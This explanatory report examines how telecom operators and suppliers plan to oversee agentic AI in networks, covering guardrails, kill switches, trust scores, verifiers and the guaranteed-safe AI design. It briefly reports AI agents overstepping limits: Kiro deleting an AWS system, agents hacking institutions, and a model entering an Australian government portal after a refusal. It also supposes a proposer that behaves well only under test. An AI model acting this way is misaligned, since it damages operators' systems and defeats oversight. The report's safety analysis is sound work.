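Telefónica is setting up a test centre for its core networks with the supplier Mavenir. The centre will simulate realistic traffic so that the two companies can try new systems before deploying them widely. Telefónica's *Redes autónomas, IA y automatización avanzada* (2026) also presents digital twins as a way to anticipate faults. In TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026), Andrea Folgueiras, the group's chief technology and information officer, stresses that the programme covers everything from design to operations,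 while some operators automate only fault management. This breadth makes the 2030 target harder to reach, because the company has to replace old processes as well as add software.

### Orange

Orange describes a four-stage path for agents in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). Philippe Ensarguet, a vice-president for cloud and software engineering, says agents will first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and finally orchestrate operations across several parts of the network. He wants operators to earn trust and prove business value at each stage rather than treat autonomy as the goal.

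Agents at each stage would handle the failing cell site from the discussion of autonomy levels differently. An assisting agent would summarise the forty alarms. A recommending agent would propose restoring the old software and wait for the engineer. An agent with boundaries might restore it at one site by itself but need permission to do so at ten. An orchestrating agent could also ask the transport network's agent to test the cables.

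People approve every change in the first two stages, so the important safety decision is where to set the boundaries in the third. A program can enforce "one site at a time" exactly, but it can't enforce "low-risk changes only" until someone lists the changes that count as low-risk. In the fourth stage, two agents can also each stay within their boundaries and still cut off the same customers together, which is the problem Statesman was built for.

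Laurent Leboucher, Orange's chief technology officer and chair of NGMN's board, calls for a path to autonomy that doesn't sacrifice reliability or control in Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks*. The Greek trade publication Infocom reports that he thinks agents need guardrails and human intervention where necessary, and that operators will have to take controlled risks while they learn. Some wrong changes will therefore reach customers, and the guardrails will determine how many customers each one affects.

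### Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone

Two competitors, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, have given a more specific account of their checks. They worked together on a proof of concept under TM Forum's Catalyst programme, in which language models read contracts and write access policies, the rules on who may connect to which network systems. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* lists four safeguards that apply before a policy goes live:

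- A dry run tries the policy out before it takes effect.
- A person must explicitly approve any high-risk change to someone's access.
- The operator introduces the policy in a controlled rollout.
- In negative testing, the team deliberately gives the AI conflicting or incomplete data to expose weaknesses in its decisions.

A contract might let a maintenance firm connect only to base stations in the north, while the model writes a policy for the whole country. A dry run could list the base stations the firm would be able to reach, but someone has to compare the list with the contract. If the system classes the change as low-risk, perhaps because the firm already has some access, nobody has to check. Negative testing wouldn't catch this error either, since it examines how the model behaves in general and not each policy it writes.

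The same article covers a paper by the American standards institute NIST, which warns that too many approval requests tire the people who answer them. This is a good reason not to send every policy to a person. NIST also warns against shared credentials and overly broad access for agents.

Steffen Krippner of Vodafone, one of the project's participants, says an agent can finish within a day a process that typically takes an engineer several weeks. His claim describes a demonstration, so it doesn't show how long the work would take with real contracts or how many of the policies would be wrong.

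### China Mobile and certificates for Level 4

Crawshaw (2025), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, counts China Mobile among the operators close to reaching Level 4 in a growing part of their networks. Several of the operators he names use agents to handle alarms and customer complaints. "Handling" a complaint can mean anything from sorting it to changing the settings of the customer's cell, so it is unclear from the term which steps still need a person's approval. According to Infocom, Guangyi Liu, China Mobile's chief expert, wants shared test environments and evidence-based checks on how agents behave.

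In March, TM Forum (2026) announced an agreement under which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, tests Chinese operators' claims on live networks. The academy measures a network's performance against TM Forum's autonomy levels and assesses the business impact. Previously, operators in China could only submit evidence for review.

TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that, by TM Forum's November count, the number of Level 4 certificates had risen within a year from 15, held by six operators, to 53, held by 20, and 87% of them came from Asia. The levels describe who performs each task, so a live test can confirm that a system repaired a fault without help. Testers would have to propose harmful repairs, preferably on a digital twin, to measure how often the system would refuse them.

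### Nokia and Google Cloud's agents

Many operators will buy agents instead of building them. On 22 June 2026 Nokia and Google Cloud announced six agents for Nokia's Assurance Center, the software with which operators monitor their networks. All six use Google's Gemini models. TeckNexus' *Nokia and Google Cloud Put AI Agents Inside Network Operations* (2026) describes their jobs:

- The router agent interprets requests, passes them to the other agents and enforces operating limits.
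- The event triage agent compares live alarms with past patterns to find the root cause.
- The KPI selector explains what each performance measure means.
- The anomaly reasoner judges whether an unusual pattern is a real fault.
- The action reasoner matches a confirmed fault with a remedy from the operator's existing catalogue of automated procedures, and attaches a confidence score.
- The dashboard agent writes reports on request.

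By default an engineer has to approve any action that touches the network. The system can carry out a repair without a person only if the operator's policy allows the action, the risk is low, and the model's confidence is high. The announcement doesn't list low-risk actions, so an operator has to draw up its own list, as with TM Forum's "high-risk command review".

The catalogue is a useful limit because the action reasoner chooses among existing procedures and doesn't write new commands, but the reasoner can still choose the wrong procedure. At the failing cell site, the catalogue could list "restore the previous software" as low-risk, but doing so would be useless because the cause was a damaged cable.

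The confidence threshold also lets some errors through even if the scores are accurate. If the threshold is 95%, actions that only just pass are wrong one time in twenty, so 200 of them a day would include about ten mistakes. The same agent recommends the action and supplies the score, so misleading alarms can distort both. A separate program that checked the site's current state before the repair would be a better safeguard.

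Nokia uses the term "glass box autonomy" for agents that show their data and reasoning so that engineers can challenge a recommendation. Renata Silva, who heads Nokia's autonomous networks business, argues that operators adopted earlier machine-learning tools slowly because engineers couldn't see how the tools reached their conclusions. The explanations should help when engineers have time to compare them with the measurements, but a fluent explanation that names the wrong cause may persuade engineers who only read it.

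The companies say the agents will cut the time it takes to solve network problems by 50% to 80%. Only the router and event triage agents were working at the time of the announcement, and Nokia planned to deliver the other four in updates running into 2027. The figure therefore can't have been measured on the complete system in ordinary use. TeckNexus points out that earlier analytics tools came with similar promises and delivered uneven results. Vivek Jaiswal of Nokia expects to have to adjust the agents for individual operators.

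### The safeguards that NGMN calls for

In its August report, NGMN presents the operators' view. It expects agents to work alongside existing automation, including Open RAN's control applications, which agents could call as tools. An agent would reason about difficult trade-offs over minutes or hours, while well-tested programs continued to make the fast adjustments.

In one example, a customer's complaint goes to an agent that covers the whole network. This agent gets a low-confidence diagnosis from the radio network's agent, then asks the core network's agent, which may identify a different cause and propose an incompatible repair. The network-wide agent resolves the conflict. For high-risk steps, a person may have to approve the repair ("human in the loop") or supervise and intervene when necessary ("human on the loop").

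NGMN sorts the safeguards by the phase of an action in which they apply. The table's last column gives an example of what can still go wrong.

| Phase | Safeguards | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Check the agent's identity, permissions and compliance with policy, simulate the change on a digital twin, and add human approval or certification for critical changes | The twin contains an outdated link capacity |
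| During | Watch the agent's behaviour, enforce policies, contain a rogue agent and fall back to a safe state | Customers lose service before the monitor reacts |
| After | Keep logs, explain the decision, audit it and update the agent's trust status | The change has already done its damage |

An agent should receive only the permissions it needs for a task, just before it needs them, and they should expire after a set time. A rule like this might have stopped Kiro from deleting AWS's cost-reporting system.

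NGMN also wants checks before and after a policy engine, the program that applies the operator's rules. An input guardrail tests whether a request is safe and valid before the engine processes it. An output guardrail checks the resulting commands before they reach live equipment, because an agent may invent a command even when the decision behind it is sound. This guardrail could easily reject a command for an interface that doesn't exist, but it would need a model of the whole network to catch a slip like the mistyped 10.200 at the four-site company.

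Operators could first run a system capable of Level 4 under human supervision, or on a small part of the network, and give it more freedom as its record improves. NGMN proposes trust scores based on measures such as the success rate of an agent's changes, and "reputation credentials" that tie this history to the agent's identity. Such a score is only informative about similar work, so a thousand correct cell restarts show very little about an agent's ability to reroute traffic. NGMN also warns that an agent that keeps learning while in use may no longer pass a test that it passed earlier.

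When something goes wrong, NGMN wants monitoring software to trigger containment and rollback, and people to have a kill switch that can also trip automatically. The switch should start an orderly shutdown that protects the network and saves the logs. A simpler system must be able to take over, since an agent in charge of repairs can't stop in the middle of one. The same applies when an agent uses up its budget. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, the project's leaders, Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, explain that an operator can tell a software engineer who has used up the month's AI budget to stop, but cutting off an agent that looks after a live service could disrupt that service.

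### Gaps in standards and open-source software

NGMN finds that many of these safeguards lack common standards. It lists twelve gaps and cautions that other organisations may already be working on some of them. Several of the gaps concern communication between agents from different suppliers. The Linux Foundation, an open-source organisation, hosts A2A, a general protocol for messages between agents. TM Forum has extended it for telecom use as A2A-T, and another Linux Foundation project, AGNTCY, is working on how agents find and identify each other. NGMN sees a risk that these efforts will produce overlapping designs.

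Agents would need a shared vocabulary as well as a shared protocol. 3GPP and TM Forum use data models that can differ in the names and scope of their terms, and manufacturers add their own. If one agent uses "service restored" to mean that the cell is transmitting, and another takes it to mean that customers can make calls, the second may close a fault on the first agent's report while customers are still affected. NGMN also finds no standard for how agents share information about the current state of the network, so two agents could plan repairs from different information.

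Other gaps affect the checks directly. NGMN finds no common framework for an agent's identity and permissions across different parts of a network. Existing frameworks lack detail on how engineers should receive an agent's request for help, correct its decision or override it. No detailed schemes exist for testing and certifying agents or for deciding when to give one more autonomy. The industry is still debating how to measure trustworthiness, and some people have suggested a kind of driving licence for agents. NGMN asks standards bodies and open-source projects to treat safe execution, fallback and rollback as basic requirements and to define what simulations and digital twins must be able to do.

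Reindl and Klas say that an operator can try out a single agent without all of these safeguards, but that provable identities become essential once several agents work on a live network. They don't know how many operators already use them.

### TM Forum's certificate for trustworthy AI

TM Forum has tried to give operators a way to document that their AI can be trusted. With IBM's research institute, it surveyed 130 AI decision-makers at 130 operators. TM Forum (2026) reported in June that 72% of the operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14%, or about 18 of the 130, could produce evidence for it.

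Before the autumn's effort, TM Forum (2026) launched a project in March that defines guardrails for secure interactions between agents. In June TM Forum (2026) added a control layer to its reference architecture for operators' software. Programs in this layer manage the agents' access to data and language models and enforce guardrails on the agents' actions, while conventional systems continue to hold the authoritative records.

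On 6 October 2026 TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* reported that TM Forum and the consulting firm Accenture had introduced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. It assesses how mature an operator's AI governance is, how well its staff are prepared, and who is accountable for the results. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on AI and data, says every principle needs "continuous, verifiable evidence" behind it.

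Several incidents that autumn had made the subject urgent. TelecomTV connects the launch with reports that AI agents had hacked institutions and companies despite their developers' safeguards. OpenAI apologised to the Australian government that same week because one of its models had broken into government systems. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request had been refused. Pearce asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits.

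An operator can answer the first and third of these questions from logs, provided the agent cannot alter them. The second is harder to answer because the explanation comes from the agent itself. EvidenceNet, the research system that collects its own observations from routers, shows how an operator could establish what happened without relying on an agent's report. But accurate records do not prevent a harmful change, such as one that disconnects a city. TM Forum's certificate assesses the organisation that runs the agents and does not replace a gate that examines each change.

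### Formal verification in these programmes

These operators and Nokia describe checking changes with rules, confidence thresholds, dry runs, digital twins and human approval. None describes a formal proof that a change preserves an invariant. NGMN's list of safeguards includes "pre-action verification and simulation", but this refers to trials on a digital twin. Telefónica's NetCheck may contain a verifier, but the company's description doesn't make this clear. The nearest clear example is Aether, a research system that uses Batfish.

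Operators have to rely on limits, trials and monitoring for energy saving and radio optimisation, because no verifier can prove how a change will affect customers' signals.

For an access policy like the maintenance firm's, by contrast, a verifier could compute every base station that the firm's packets can reach and compare the result with an invariant such as "contractors for the north can't reach equipment in the south". It would reject the nationwide policy however confident the model was, without taking up an engineer's time. Someone would still have to write the invariant from the contract, and could misread the contract too.

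## What network engineers say about trusting automation and verifiers

Operators' programmes for agentic AI rarely mention formal proofs, and few engineers use the tools that could supply them. To find out why, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed 30 network engineers and interviewed ten more for *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (2025). Eight of the 30 worked on company networks, seven for Internet providers, four for cloud providers, three in government and eight elsewhere. Their networks ranged from under 50 devices to over 5,000.

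Two thirds of those surveyed had heard of network verification, but only nine people (30%) had tried it. The interviewees mostly knew of Batfish. Two of the ten had tried to use it in production, and none was using it at the time.

Among the survey respondents who knew about verifiers, 74% said that a lack of support for the protocols or features they use was one of the biggest barriers to using them, and 52% complained that verifiers don't fit in with existing tools and ways of working. Of all respondents, 93% run equipment from several manufacturers, and Batfish needs a separate parser for each configuration language.

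These percentages describe roughly twenty people, so one different answer would move them by about five points. The researchers recruited through network operations forums and participants' contacts, which probably attracted engineers who are more interested in tools than average. If so, the share of all engineers who have tried a verifier is below 30%.

Google tried and failed to use Batfish on its global network between 2017 and 2021. In 2025 the company gave it 1,500 configurations from production routers, and Batfish could not read any of them because they contained unsupported features.

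### Real router software in place of a model

Krentsel and colleagues propose to keep Batfish's check of the forwarding tables but to obtain the tables from emulated routers instead of a simulation:

1. Software starts an emulated copy of the network, in which each router runs its manufacturer's real software with the proposed configuration.
2. The emulated routers exchange routes until their tables stop changing.
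3. Batfish checks the resulting tables for every packet.

The comparison with ordinary Batfish used small networks. In one with six routers and configurations of 62 to 82 lines each, Batfish did not recognise 38 to 42 lines per router. Some only controlled things like status lights, but others affected how packets travel. In a row of three routers, Batfish reported that packets would be lost, but the real software delivered them. Batfish had ignored a router's address because it expected another command to come first. A gate that relied on this result would have rejected a working configuration.

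The proposal mainly gives up the formal model's ability to cover many failures at once. Checking that a network survives the loss of any one of 1,000 links takes 1,000 runs of the emulator. An emulated copy of 30 of Google's routers took about three minutes to settle, and at that rate the runs would take 50 hours on one emulated network. Those links also form 499,500 pairs that could fail together. Running copies in parallel helps with single failures but soon becomes impractical for combinations.

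A single run can also miss outcomes that depend on which message reaches a router first. The self-evolving verifiers described earlier keep the model and use an emulator to correct it.

### What IT staff expect from AI

*AI-Driven NetOps* (McGillicuddy, 2026) reports on a survey about AI tools for network management, conducted for the research firm EMA in November 2025 with 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe. About 68% thought AI could best help network staff by speeding up their work, 58% chose reducing errors, and 58% chose reducing routine work.

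Their experience was more mixed. Of those surveyed, 47% said AI tools gave false or mistaken insights "somewhat" or "very" often, and only 31% completely trusted the tools' output. In all, 35% called their organisation's use of AI in network management a complete success. APMdigest's *IT organizations are improving network management with intelligent systems* puts that share at 30% in EMA's 2021 survey and 36% two years later. It has hardly changed since language models became common, although the earlier surveys covered older kinds of AI.

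McGillicuddy also asked about closed loops, in which AI acts on the network without a person. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted this extensively, 50% wanted it only for low-risk operations, and 2% did not want it at all. Among respondents who completely trusted their AI tools, 69% chose "extensively". The question was how far the organisation was "ready" to allow such actions, but the answers began with "We want to". Someone who hopes for closed loops in five years but would not switch one on today could reasonably have picked either of the first two answers.

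When respondents chose the engineering tasks they most wanted AI to improve, change and configuration management ranked eighth out of nine. In an interview, a network tools architect at a large retailer ruled out letting AI decide on a configuration change but liked the idea of AI checks before and after one. Aether divides the work the same way. A weak checker can be as harmful as a weak proposer, so this division may be less cautious than it seems. EvidenceNet's language-model reviewers, for example, were weak checkers.

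Respondents also said how suppliers could earn their trust, and the most popular answer, at 56%, was openness about mistakes and lessons learned. Half wanted to see which data an insight came from, 47% wanted charts of how the AI reached it, and 45% wanted to be able to confirm it by hand. The options included neither a tested rollback nor a proof that a change preserves an invariant, so the survey can't show whether engineers would ask for either before letting AI act.

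### How sponsors and wording affect the results

Suppliers paid for this research. EMA (2026) calls its research independent and names seven sponsors, including IBM and Broadcom, which sells software for monitoring networks. Broadcom was also the only sponsor of Dimensional Research's *The State of Network Operations, 2026* (2025), a survey of 857 professionals on five continents.

| | EMA | Dimensional Research |
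|---|---|---|
| Whose trust | The respondent's own | The company's operations team's |
| Trust in what | Insights and information from AI | "AI-based functionality" |
| Complete trust | 31% | 29% |
| Some trust | 64% | 53% |
| Less than that | 4% | 18% |
| Managers and executives among respondents | 57% | 78% |

Dimensional Research reported in its summary that 71% of respondents don't fully trust AI to make decisions about network operations, but the survey question didn't mention decisions. An engineer who lets AI summarise alarms but would never let it change a route could answer "somewhat trust" and be among the 71%. Dimensional Research could equally have reported from the same data that 82% trust AI completely or somewhat.

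Most respondents were managers or executives describing their teams' trust. McGillicuddy's results suggest that executives and technical staff see things differently: 86% of executives said their network staff used suppliers' AI features all the time, compared with 72% of engineers and other technical specialists.

Sponsorship could push the trust figures up or down, because a supplier benefits both from evidence of demand and from evidence of a problem that its product solves. Dimensional Research concludes that network teams lack visibility into their networks, and its report advertises a Broadcom product that provides that visibility. The report also gives the share of companies with mature automation as 37% in the summary but 27% in the body. The two surveys' similar figures for complete trust are some reassurance, but both surveys collected opinions, and neither measured what engineers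 do with AI.

For *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running a temporary network of about 700 devices for a 2025 trade show in Tokyo. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, could read design documents and send commands to routers. Users approved of 68% of the answers they rated, but they rated fewer than one answer in ten.

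Manufacturers' specialists, who had received slides instead of an in-person explanation, approved of only 44%, and some asked for things the chatbot couldn't do. About 15% of the chatbot's commands contained syntax errors. The researchers had disabled commands that change device configurations, so the study does not show whether the engineers would have trusted the chatbot to make changes.

### Barriers and the evidence for them

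Missing features are the best-documented barrier, because surveyed engineers complained about them and the same problem appeared in Google's test. Keeping a verifier up to date is also hard. Over seven years, users reported more than 800 problems with Batfish's network model and how it reads configurations, even though its developers regularly compare it with real routers.

The evidence on explanations comes from surveys such as McGillicuddy's, in which 27% of respondents had trouble auditing or verifying AI's results. This shows that people want explanations, but not that explanations lead to better decisions. Verifiers can be hard to understand too. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) surveyed 16 experienced users of tools that check security protocols. They struggled to interpret failed proofs and to confirm that a model matched the real protocol. Network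 verifiers have an advantage because they can show the engineer a packet that goes astray.

The survey evidence on the effort of writing specifications comes from another field. In *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), developers and auditors of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, named this effort as a main barrier. Krentsel and colleagues published no figure for it, so the case that it matters in networks rests on opinion and analogy. Mahajan's remedy of checking only what a change alters can reduce the effort, but the engineer still has to judge whether each difference is intended.

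Three other barriers rest on opinion alone:

- Old equipment. A manager at an energy company told McGillicuddy that no AI model could find its way around his old network. The retailer's architect reported more than 200,000 duplicate addresses, which is a problem with records as much as with age.
- Loss of skill. Neither supplier-funded survey reports asking about it. A tools lead at a bank already calls packet analysis "kind of a lost art" and hopes AI will help with it. In Tokyo, 44% of junior engineers' exchanges were requests for explanations, so a chatbot might also build skill, but the researchers did not test what anyone learned.
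- Unclear responsibility after an outage. EMA's lists of barriers don't include it, and no survey here measures whether fear of blame keeps engineers from automating.

An outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom operator, shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. During a firewall upgrade on 18 September 2025, about 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through part of its network failed. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the failure has been linked to several deaths. According to RNZ (2025), a review found that Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions, and that Nokia had chosen and approved a procedure that shut down equipment without redirecting calls. Optus's chairman announced financial penalties and possible dismissals. If an AI agent had proposed the procedure, the dispute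 would also have involved the agent's supplier.

### Refusing sound tools and approving bad changes

An engineer can make two opposite mistakes with an automated tool: refuse it although it works, or accept its proposals without reading them.

It is hard to show that engineers are wrong to reject a verifier, because refusing is a mistake only if the tool works on their particular network. None of the ten engineers Krentsel and colleagues interviewed was using a verifier, but if Batfish can't read their configurations, they are right not to rely on it. The energy company's manager blamed human error for all of his network's outages and wanted AI to take over that part of the work, but he couldn't see how AI would have prevented one faulty firewall rule that took several people to fix. None of the surveys estimates how many outages a rejected tool would have prevented.

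The evidence for careless approval is stronger, although it comes from changes that people proposed. On 8 July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks for about a day, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Staff deleted a filter while tidying configuration files, and the resulting flood of routes crashed the core routers.

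Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high-risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to "Low", so the change did not need laboratory tests or higher-level approval. The company's audit of the change also missed the error.

Five successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if each phase had a one-in-five chance of causing an outage, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The phases also involved different changes, so the first five gave little evidence about what deleting a filter would do. NGMN's proposed trust scores for agents have the same weakness. Xona Partners found that limiting how many routes each core router accepts could have prevented the crash, and such a limit works regardless of who approved the change.

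The American operator AT&T's mobile network failed in all 50 states for at least 12 hours in February 2024, after a configuration error went live without peer review. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet* quotes the American regulator, the FCC, as finding that AT&T's own procedures required that review and that nobody detected the error beforehand. The FCC (2024) judged that following recommended practices would probably have prevented or limited the outage.

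Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure chosen for an Optus upgrade, but the upgrade still went ahead without calls being redirected, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The post criticises the official review of the outage for listing engineers' mistakes instead of avoiding blame. Punishment could make reviewers read more carefully, or it could make them refuse any proposal from a tool they don't fully understand.

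Reports of few errors don't prove that a tool is good. In McGillicuddy's survey, engineers and architects noticed AI's mistakes more often than managers did. Among organisations that called their AI projects a complete success, 48% reported frequent errors and 51% reported infrequent ones. He suggests that the most successful organisations may be good at catching mistakes. Some organisations that reported few errors may have better tools, and others may not be checking.

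## How the cases compare with the guaranteed-safe AI design

To decide how far to trust a gate, an engineer needs to know what it assumes about the network, which faults it checks for and how thoroughly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grade these three things separately. They write about AI in general, including future systems more intelligent than people, and argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in such systems. Their design doesn't depend on how the AI works internally, so the same scales can grade the ordinary programs that manage networks.

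### The design and its levels

In the design, an AI system can't act on the world directly, because a verifier has to approve its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it meets three conditions:

- The safety specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computer does more work.
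- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should overstate the possible effects if that is feasible.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only the output itself. It could confirm, for example, that a proposed configuration contains no forbidden command, but not that West can still reach the data centre once the configuration is applied.

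The paper ranks the ways of building each component by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions buried in the training data and code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
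| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic with learned parts for human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
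| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

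Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its own machinery and a looser model of the people around it.

None of the paper's eight worked examples is about a telecom network. The closest is a data centre where an AI system allocates computing power among customers. Its world model describes how the customers are kept apart, which is the isolation property that network verifiers check. Its specification covers business agreements, legal limits on computing and attempted break-ins. The paper also names information and communication technology among the critical infrastructure that the approach could help secure.

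### Six systems on the same scales

The grades apply the definitions of Dalrymple and colleagues to each system below, as its developers or operators describe it. Dalrymple and colleagues did not grade any of these systems themselves, and several of the grades are close calls.

| System | Proposer | World model | Specification | Check | Timing of the check | Rollback | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
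| Self-organising networks | Rule-based functions | Level 0: a baseline of past performance | Level 3: conflict rules and performance thresholds | Level 1: measurements of the affected cells | Conflicts before the change, performance after it | Automatic undo requests, in research systems | Choice of functions, limits and priorities |
| Statesman | Upgrade, repair and traffic programs | Level 3: graph of the network with all pending changes | Level 3: connectivity and capacity | Level 9: exact calculation on the graph | Before the change | Someone proposes the old values, which the checker tests again | Operators set the invariants |
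| Lumi | Learned translator of an operator's request | Level 0: none | Level 1: what the operator meant | Level 0: the operator reads the translation | Before the change | None described | Every translation |
| Aether | Engineer or outside software | Level 3 for Batfish, Level 1 for the neural network RouteNet | Level 2: tests that agents derive from a ticket | Level 1: tests that agents choose and run | Before the change | Left to other tools | Final decision to deploy |
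| PACIFISTA | Suppliers of the xApps | Level 0: profiles of applications tested alone | Level 3: a tolerance for conflict severity | Level 2: standard tests | Once, at installation | Remove the application | Tolerance, ranking and test conditions |
| AWS's DNS automation | DNS Planner | Level 0: none in the check | Level 3: a plan must be newer than the last one | Level 0: one comparison of plans | Once, before the Enactor starts writing | Engineers restored the records by hand | None for each plan |

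Statesman comes closest to the design. Its world model is hard to grade because Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers build by hand at Level 4 or 5, but their definition of Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model agrees with physical law, and nobody has proved this of Statesman's graph. Even Level 3 is generous, since the graph contains no probabilities. It records a switch as either up or down and does not represent the chance that a cable fails a second after the last reading. The verifier earns Level 9 for the network as it will be after all pending changes, provided that the checker's own code is correct, but it earns no credit for the moments in between.

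Aether uses a stronger verifier than Statesman but gets a lower grade. A single Batfish query is at Level 9, because it covers every packet in the model. But language-model agents decide which queries to run, and the only measure of how well they choose is how often they caught planted faults in tests. The specification is at Level 2 because it starts as an engineer's ticket that a language model interprets. If people audited each test before Aether ran it, as an advisory board does in the manual process, the specification would be close to Level 5.

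Lumi's specification is at Level 1 because the operator judges each translation against her own idea of what she asked for. She is the only judge, whereas the paper describes a pool of judges. The translations are written in Nile, a formal language, but they are the output being checked, not the specification.

The grades for self-organising networks apply to the functions that adjust radio settings. The model-checking work on cell identifiers would score much higher, with a verifier at Level 9.

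PACIFISTA draws a graph that links applications, parameters and performance measures. The graph resembles a causal model but records only that a link exists. The severity score compares how two applications each behaved alone and does not predict what they will do together.

AWS's check is hard to grade. It compared plan numbers exactly, but the result was out of date by the time the Enactor wrote the record. The check therefore guaranteed nothing about the write, so it gets Level 0. None of the three scales accounts for timing, so a check that runs an hour too early gets the same grade as one that runs at the moment of the change, although Dalrymple and colleagues discuss monitoring and expiring approvals elsewhere in the paper. The specification scale also doesn't account for omissions. Statesman's and AWS's rules are both at Level 3, but AWS's left out the most important property, that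 an endpoint must never be empty.

In their survey of network automation, Zhang and colleagues say that a system's degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether it can be trusted to change a network. They would instead judge it by what it can infer, what it can verify and what it has authority to execute. The cases in the table support this view. The xApps that PACIFISTA admits after a Level 2 check act several times a second without approval, while Lumi asks a person about every request but has no verifier.

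### What makes networks a good fit

Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can build a world model by hand where they know or control the operating environment, as with aircraft controllers. A wired network meets this condition better than most systems because its operator can read every router's configuration and repeat the routers' calculations.

The important properties of a network are also easy to state. "No packet from outside reaches the payroll servers" is either true or false of a set of forwarding tables. The paper offers no exact definition of harm, however, for a chatbot that must not give harmful advice. It suggests specifying safety for the whole system when a component's task is too vague to specify. A gate does this for a learned optimiser, since it can require that no link carries more than 80% of its capacity without anyone having to define a good routing decision.

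An operator can usually hold a change back while a program checks it. Refusing the change leaves the network as it was, which is often safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a moving car is different because its controller can't simply switch off, so they want a trusted backup that can take over. A network with a broken link is more like the car, because every refused repair prolongs the outage. Google had such a fallback in 2019, but its network ran for only a few minutes without its control plane.

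Checking each change also protects against a proposer that behaves well only under test. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that an AI system might detect a test environment and change its behaviour there. An xApp that did this would pass PACIFISTA's profiling and then act differently on the live network. It could not deceive Statesman's checker in this way, because the checker itself computes the effect of each proposed change.

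Such a gate takes less work per use as operators reuse it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once there is a specification and a verification method, checking another AI system will take little work. Statesman already works this way for its three applications. This benefit lasts only while the world model stays current, and every new router feature can make the model out of date. Protogeros and colleagues report that Alibaba continuously compares its verifier with its live long-distance network, and that its operators want an automated way to find out why the two differ.

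### Radio, traffic and other owners

Radio performance doesn't fit the design well, because operators have no complete model of how signals travel. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling complex behaviour by modelling a set of possibilities and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. In the restaurant example, a phone returned from cell B to cell A once A was 3 dB plus the offset stronger, and the connection failed at a difference of about 6 dB. Suppose the model's estimate of interference can be 3 dB too low. The connection might then fail at a difference of 3 dB, so a gate that guarantees the call won't drop would have to refuse every offset above 0. The guarantee would be sound, but the load balancer could no longer move phones out of the crowded cell.

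Traffic can be handled with probabilities, but these wear away over many decisions. The paper gives a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each approved change counts as a step and the traffic forecast is wrong for one change in a thousand, an operator that makes 1,000 changes a year is guaranteed only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of a year without a violation. For an xApp that makes 345,600 decisions a day, with an error rate of one in a million, the guaranteed chance of a single day without a violation is 71%. These are minimum figures, because many wrong forecasts do no harm. Even so, a proof about a fast control loop means little unless the model it relies on is very accurate.

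When a network has several owners, no verifier can read all the configurations. A verifier can partly work around this by treating the neighbours' behaviour as unknown. The verifiers that Protogeros and colleagues want to extend can cover every possible route announcement from outside, so an operator could prove that its payroll servers stay isolated whatever its neighbours do. The operator can't prove that a customer on another network can reach its website, because that depends on the other network.

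Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will let parties cooperate without much trust, as verification did for nuclear treaties. A neighbouring network could, for example, supply a certificate that it never passes on false routes. The operator would still need a reason to believe that the certificate describes the configuration on the neighbour's routers. The operator could instead observe the routers directly, but EvidenceNet, which collects its evidence from routers, also assumes that their reports are truthful.

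### Changes after the check and gaps in the specification

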